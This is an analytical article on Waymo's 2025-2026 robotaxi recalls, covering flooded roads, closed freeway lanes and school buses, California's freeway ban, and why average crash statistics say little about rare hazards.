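On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles an hour. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on instead of stopping. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

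By the end of the same day, Waymo had restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. It narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation", in effect the ODD that its cars follow from day to day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

The restrictions did not make a car stop when it reached deep water. In its 11 May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy and told the company to file an amended report. The restrictions may also have been too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restrictions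 concerned faster roads, which may be why they left some flooded streets open to the cars.

### Freeways opened, closed and reopened

Waymo took much longer to widen its domain. It tried freeways in Phoenix in 2024, with employees as the first passengers, and began freeway service in California in November 2025. On 21 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, approved a much larger area. It covers the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

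Waymo then needed a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the wider ODD, according to its *Advice Letter 0004*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the larger service area to August 2026, nine months after the DMV's approval.

An older California DMV notice shows roughly how the state defines such a domain. It allowed Waymo's cars to drive in parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles an hour, including in rain and light fog. A freeway lane that a road crew has closed on a dry night can meet all of these conditions.

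Waymo cars first had trouble with closed lanes in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which the cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures.

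On 18 May seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

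Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June it installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. It also changed its procedures to keep cars out of planned closures and to give remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one.

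Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. According to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), public rides returned at the end of July, first in Phoenix.

### Eleven more entries

In the autumn, Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again, as the company described in a filing of 19 November for recall 26E086. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an account on a car enthusiasts' website, reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, adds that Waymo had changed its operating scope three days before the 9 November incidents to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures.

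On 6 November a Waymo car also tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, holding back all traffic so that someone could clear debris from the road. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block the car with their vehicles before it stayed back.

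The accounts leave some doubt about whether the narrower scope failed. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports the DMV's statement that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. According to Infobae's description of Waymo's filing, three cars drove through coned-off roadworks on 9 November. If these were separate events, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes within three days of the new limits. If they were the same event and the DMV's date is right, it happened before Waymo changed the scope and is not evidence against the change. Waymo's dates probably deserve more weight, because it has the cars' records and knows when it changed their scope, and on those dates the new limits failed to keep the cars out of the roadworks.

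On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, and the company stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The public learned of the ban on 17 November. The DMV said in its statement that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the Highway 101 incident occurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

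The ban has no end date. Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, which the DMV will then review. Meanwhile, the cars may still carry passengers on ordinary streets. Freedom Bunker attributes the ban's narrow scope to rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026, which let it restrict part of a company's operation. Cruise, an earlier robotaxi company, had lost its permits for commercial service and driverless testing altogether, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

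Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's entire driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on the remedy when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the recall on 20 November.

### School buses, before and after the fix

Waymo handled an earlier problem by changing its software, and did not restrict where or when the cars could drive. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon.

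NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an update. Waymo's software had long included features to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. A car waiting behind a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. The roads and buses had not changed, but a car that could be trusted near a school in August could no longer be trusted there in late September.

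Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district also asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the violations continued after the correction and that the district repeated its request in January.

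One of these violations followed a remote assistant's mistake rather than the fault in the recall. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The software had passed a doubtful case to a person, as its designers intended. The restriction Austin had asked for would have prevented the violation, because 7:55 falls within the hours on the district's list.

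In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

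### Restricting and repairing

The recall filings, and the reports of the one from November, show how long each change took:

| Problem | First event | Restriction on where or when the cars drove | Software correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None in the filing | 5–17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction, spring | 11 April 2026 | After 20 April, and again on 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 |
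| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April | In development on 11 May |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn | From 1 October 2026 | Narrowed on 6 November, all commercial freeway rides stopped on 11 November | In development on 20 November |

Waymo could restrict its cars about a day after deciding to, whereas correcting the software took weeks. The decision itself was sometimes slow. One flooded car led to new limits the same day, but cars entered closed lanes eight times over about five weeks before the company narrowed its scope in November. The cost of a restriction may explain part of the difference. Avoiding a few roads during heavy rain loses few fares, but Austin's hours would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day, and a freeway ban makes many trips longer and some impossible.

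A map or a weather rule can keep cars away from a hazard only if someone can predict where and when it will occur. Floods are fairly easy to predict, because heavy rain can be forecast and water tends to collect in the same low places. School buses run on school days at known hours. Road authorities schedule many freeway closures, so a company can mark them on its maps in advance. But crews sometimes start late, close a different lane or respond to an emergency, and then the car has to recognise any traffic cones by itself.

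Traffic breaks and hand signals are even harder to predict, since officers use them wherever they need to. The company's other recall of 19 November concerns a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. AutoSpies reports that an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, but passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November, six months after the crash. A map could have prevented this crash only by excluding every junction where police might direct traffic.

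If a company can't predict exactly where a hazard will be, it has to exclude a larger area to be sure of avoiding it. Waymo could not list every closed lane, so the only sure way to keep its cars out of them was to stop driving on freeways.

Faster communication could make smaller exclusions possible. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can electronically tell a company to have its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. That would help at a fire or a burst water main. But a car going 65 miles an hour covers more than two miles in two minutes, and somebody has to send the message first. The Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident on Interstate 280. In incidents like that one, safety still depends on the car detecting the danger in time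 and responding correctly, the same problem NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's late visibility alerts.

### What a good average leaves out

Waymo's overall record is good. The company claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers (Scripps News, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also reports a claim of 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury, over miles driven without a human at the wheel.

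Waymo supplies the data for these claims and compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025) describes that method for earlier figures, which showed 78 per cent fewer injury crashes. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that outside analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

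Even if these figures are exactly right, they reveal very little about closed lanes. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars have one in the same distance of ordinary driving, which is 95 per cent fewer. Suppose also that 10,000 of the 100 million miles run beside closed freeway lanes, and that the cars are 100 times as dangerous there as human drivers. At their usual rate, human drivers would have 0.002 serious crashes in those 10,000 miles, so Waymo's cars would have 0.2. The cars' total would rise from 1 to 1.2, and they would still have 94 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. (The numbers are invented, but the share of driving beside closed lanes is certainly small.)

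The real average is even less sensitive, because it counts only crashes. Waymo says none of the 11 autumn entries caused a collision, so they don't change its crash statistics. That is only partly reassuring, because 11 entries without a collision are consistent with a true rate of nearly one collision in every four entries. The crash statistics also don't record how close each car came to a worker.

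A crash count that ignores distance can mislead in the opposite direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, but the company also does far more driverless driving there than anyone else. The California Assembly Transportation Committee puts Waymo's distance in the state at 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, when no other company had a permit for commercial service. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

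Better evidence about freeways would be how often the cars stayed out of the closed lanes they approached, compared with human drivers. Waymo has offered something closer to this for school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week, and that after the November 2025 update they did so better than human drivers. Human drivers set a low standard here. The NTSB found that five other vehicles passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January. Comparing how the cars and human drivers behave near school buses could show whether the cars are a danger there, which the general crash rate can't do.

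### Recalls as routine, or as a warning

A Waymo spokesperson described the two recalls of 19 November as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", as quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The spokesperson added that the company was validating and refining its technology as it moved into more complex driving environments. Waymo had responded to an earlier CNN investigation of dangerous manoeuvres by calling such events largely isolated.

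This view has considerable merit. No test before release could include every arrangement of cones, and under the UN rules, manufacturers are also expected to learn from vehicles in service. Waymo found the first school-bus case itself, without waiting for a citation or a crash. It restricted its cars after the flood before it had a remedy, and it halted freeway rides in states where no regulator had told it to. A company that filed fewer recalls might be looking less hard for problems.

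The DMV judged the freeways differently, because cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo had restricted them, corrected the software and returned them to service. It did not dispute the company's average or stop its service on ordinary streets. Road workers were most at risk, though they had not chosen to ride in a driverless car and could not stop relying on one.

The DMV has the stronger case here. Learning from service is easiest to defend when each correction ends one kind of failure. The June update was meant to keep cars out of freeway construction zones, but by October they were driving into closed lanes again. Waymo may have corrected one cause and then encountered another, since a car can misread a closure in many ways. But the workers behind the cones face the same danger whatever the cause, and the June update did not protect them well enough for driverless freeway service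 to resume.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence about closures while a person can intervene. By the 3/n rule, its cars would have to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo would have to count each time a specialist took over to prevent an entry as an entry. Planned closures are common enough to provide that many encounters, but traffic breaks are much rarer, and Waymo may have to stage them on a test track.
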